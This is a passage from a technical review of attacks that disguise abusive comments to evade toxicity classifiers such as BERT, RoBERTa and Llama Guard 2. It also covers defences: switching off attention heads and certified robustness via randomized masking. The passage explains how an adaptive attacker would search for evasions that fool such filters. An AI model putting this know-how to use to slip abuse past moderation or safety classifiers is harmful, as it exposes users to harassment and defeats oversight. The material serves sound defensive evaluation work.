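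Chai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, but it isn't clear that their attacks used this knowledge. For their first experiment, they say only that they used the attacks to generate altered texts from the test set. In the second, they evaluated every defence on the same prepared sets of altered texts, which rules out adaptation. An adaptive attacker would search on the final average and keep changes that also lower the scores of the rewrites. The rewrites can vary between submissions, so the tester should repeat promising queries instead of treating one low average as a success.

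The paper also derives a lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict, and this bound rises with the number of rewrites. The derivation assumes that the submitted comment has the same expected score as its rewrites. An attacker chooses a comment because its score is unusually low, so the bound doesn't hold against a search-based attack.

### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to remove the parts of a model that their attack exploited. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, which control how information from one word affects the processing of others. The researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured whether this reduced the loss on texts that had fooled the model. They then switched off the two heads whose removal reduced the loss most, without retraining the model.

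On the stored Jigsaw texts, accuracy rose from 0% to 66.0% for BERT and 73.1% for RoBERTa. Accuracy on unaltered comments fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the defence appears to have almost no downside.

However, most of those stored texts were harmless comments that the attack had made the classifier flag. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested sets with different shares of toxic text:

| | BERT, 10% toxic | BERT, 90% toxic | RoBERTa, 10% toxic | RoBERTa, 90% toxic |
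|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on altered text | 66.5 points | 7.3 points | 87.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Loss on unaltered text | 0.9 points | 18.6 points | 1.7 points | 36.9 points |

If a share $q$ of the texts is toxic, the overall gain is a weighted average of the gain on toxic texts, $g_t$, and on harmless ones, $g_h$:

$$g(q) = q\,g_t + (1-q)\,g_h.$$

The reported gains at five different shares of toxic texts lie almost on a straight line. Extending the line gives a gain on harmless texts of about 74 points for BERT and 97 for RoBERTa, and a gain on toxic texts of about zero for both. Switching off these heads made the Jigsaw classifiers less likely to flag any text. This corrected the false alarms but did not help the classifiers catch disguised abuse, and it made them miss far more undisguised abuse. The overall loss on unaltered comments was small only because few of them were toxic.

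The method worked better on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups. RoBERTa gained 38 points on altered text when 90% of the texts were toxic, with no loss on unaltered text. For Llama Guard 2, switching off one head raised accuracy on altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure whether accuracy fell on unaltered ones.

The researchers scored the altered models on texts made to fool the intact ones, so the attacker could not adapt in any of these tests. They also checked their choice of heads on a second half of the texts, which shows that the result holds for other texts from the same attack. However, a new gradient search on the altered model could exploit different heads.

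For comparison, they trained classifiers on small shifts of the word vectors, and the results were unstable. BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw texts was 42.7% after three passes through the data and 10.9% after four. The comparison uses the best pass, but a developer would have to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results.

### What a certificate guarantees

Instead of searching for an evasion, a developer can try to prove that none exists. A certificate states that a classifier gives the same verdict to every permitted version of a comment. If $A(x)$ is the set of those versions, then

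$$F(x') = F(x) \text{ for every } x' \in A(x).$$

A certificate covers an attacker who adapts their search method, provided they stay within the permitted edits. If those edits are replacements from a fixed list of synonyms, the certificate guarantees nothing about misspellings or synonyms missing from the list. It also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. If the list allows "geeks" as a replacement for "idiots", a certified toxic verdict on a comment containing "idiots" means that the classifier will also flag the harmless version with "geeks".

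Certificates give an upper bound on the true evasion rate, and attacks give a lower bound. If 30% of the comments a classifier catches have certificates, and an attack limited to the same permitted edits succeeds on 50% of the caught comments, then between 50% and 70% of them have a working evasion.

Many methods certify a classifier that votes over random versions of the comment. Suppose it keeps $k$ of the $n$ words, masks the rest, and labels the comment toxic if more than half of the masked versions look toxic. An attacker who changes $d$ words can affect only the versions that include at least one of them. The share of toxic votes can therefore fall by at most

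$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If the share of toxic votes exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$, no change to $d$ words can reverse the verdict. A developer who samples the versions instead of checking them all must use a lower confidence limit for that share, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

Insults are hard to certify this way. In "only a clueless fool would post this", suppose the classifier labels a masked version toxic exactly when it contains "clueless" or "fool". With three of the seven words kept, 25 of the 35 possible versions are toxic, or 71%. Changing one word can affect 43% of the versions, so a certificate requires more than 93% of the votes to be toxic. Keeping more words raises the toxic share but also lets one changed word affect more versions, and no choice of $k$ gives a certificate for this sentence.

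Chai and colleagues also criticise certification methods that sample altered versions of a text for treating all words alike, although attackers target the most influential ones. The guarantee still holds whichever words the attacker chooses, but it may cover too few changes to be useful. In their comparison, a synonym attack succeeded on 47.2% of the rumour texts with SAFER, a certification method that classifies versions with randomly chosen synonyms, and on 58.3% without it. The 47.2% is a measured rate rather than a certified one. It is consistent with the certificates because a method may certify only some texts and an attack may use synonyms outside the method's list. A developer who reports certified robustness for abuse detection should give the share of toxic comments with certificates, the exact edits covered and the rate of false alarms.
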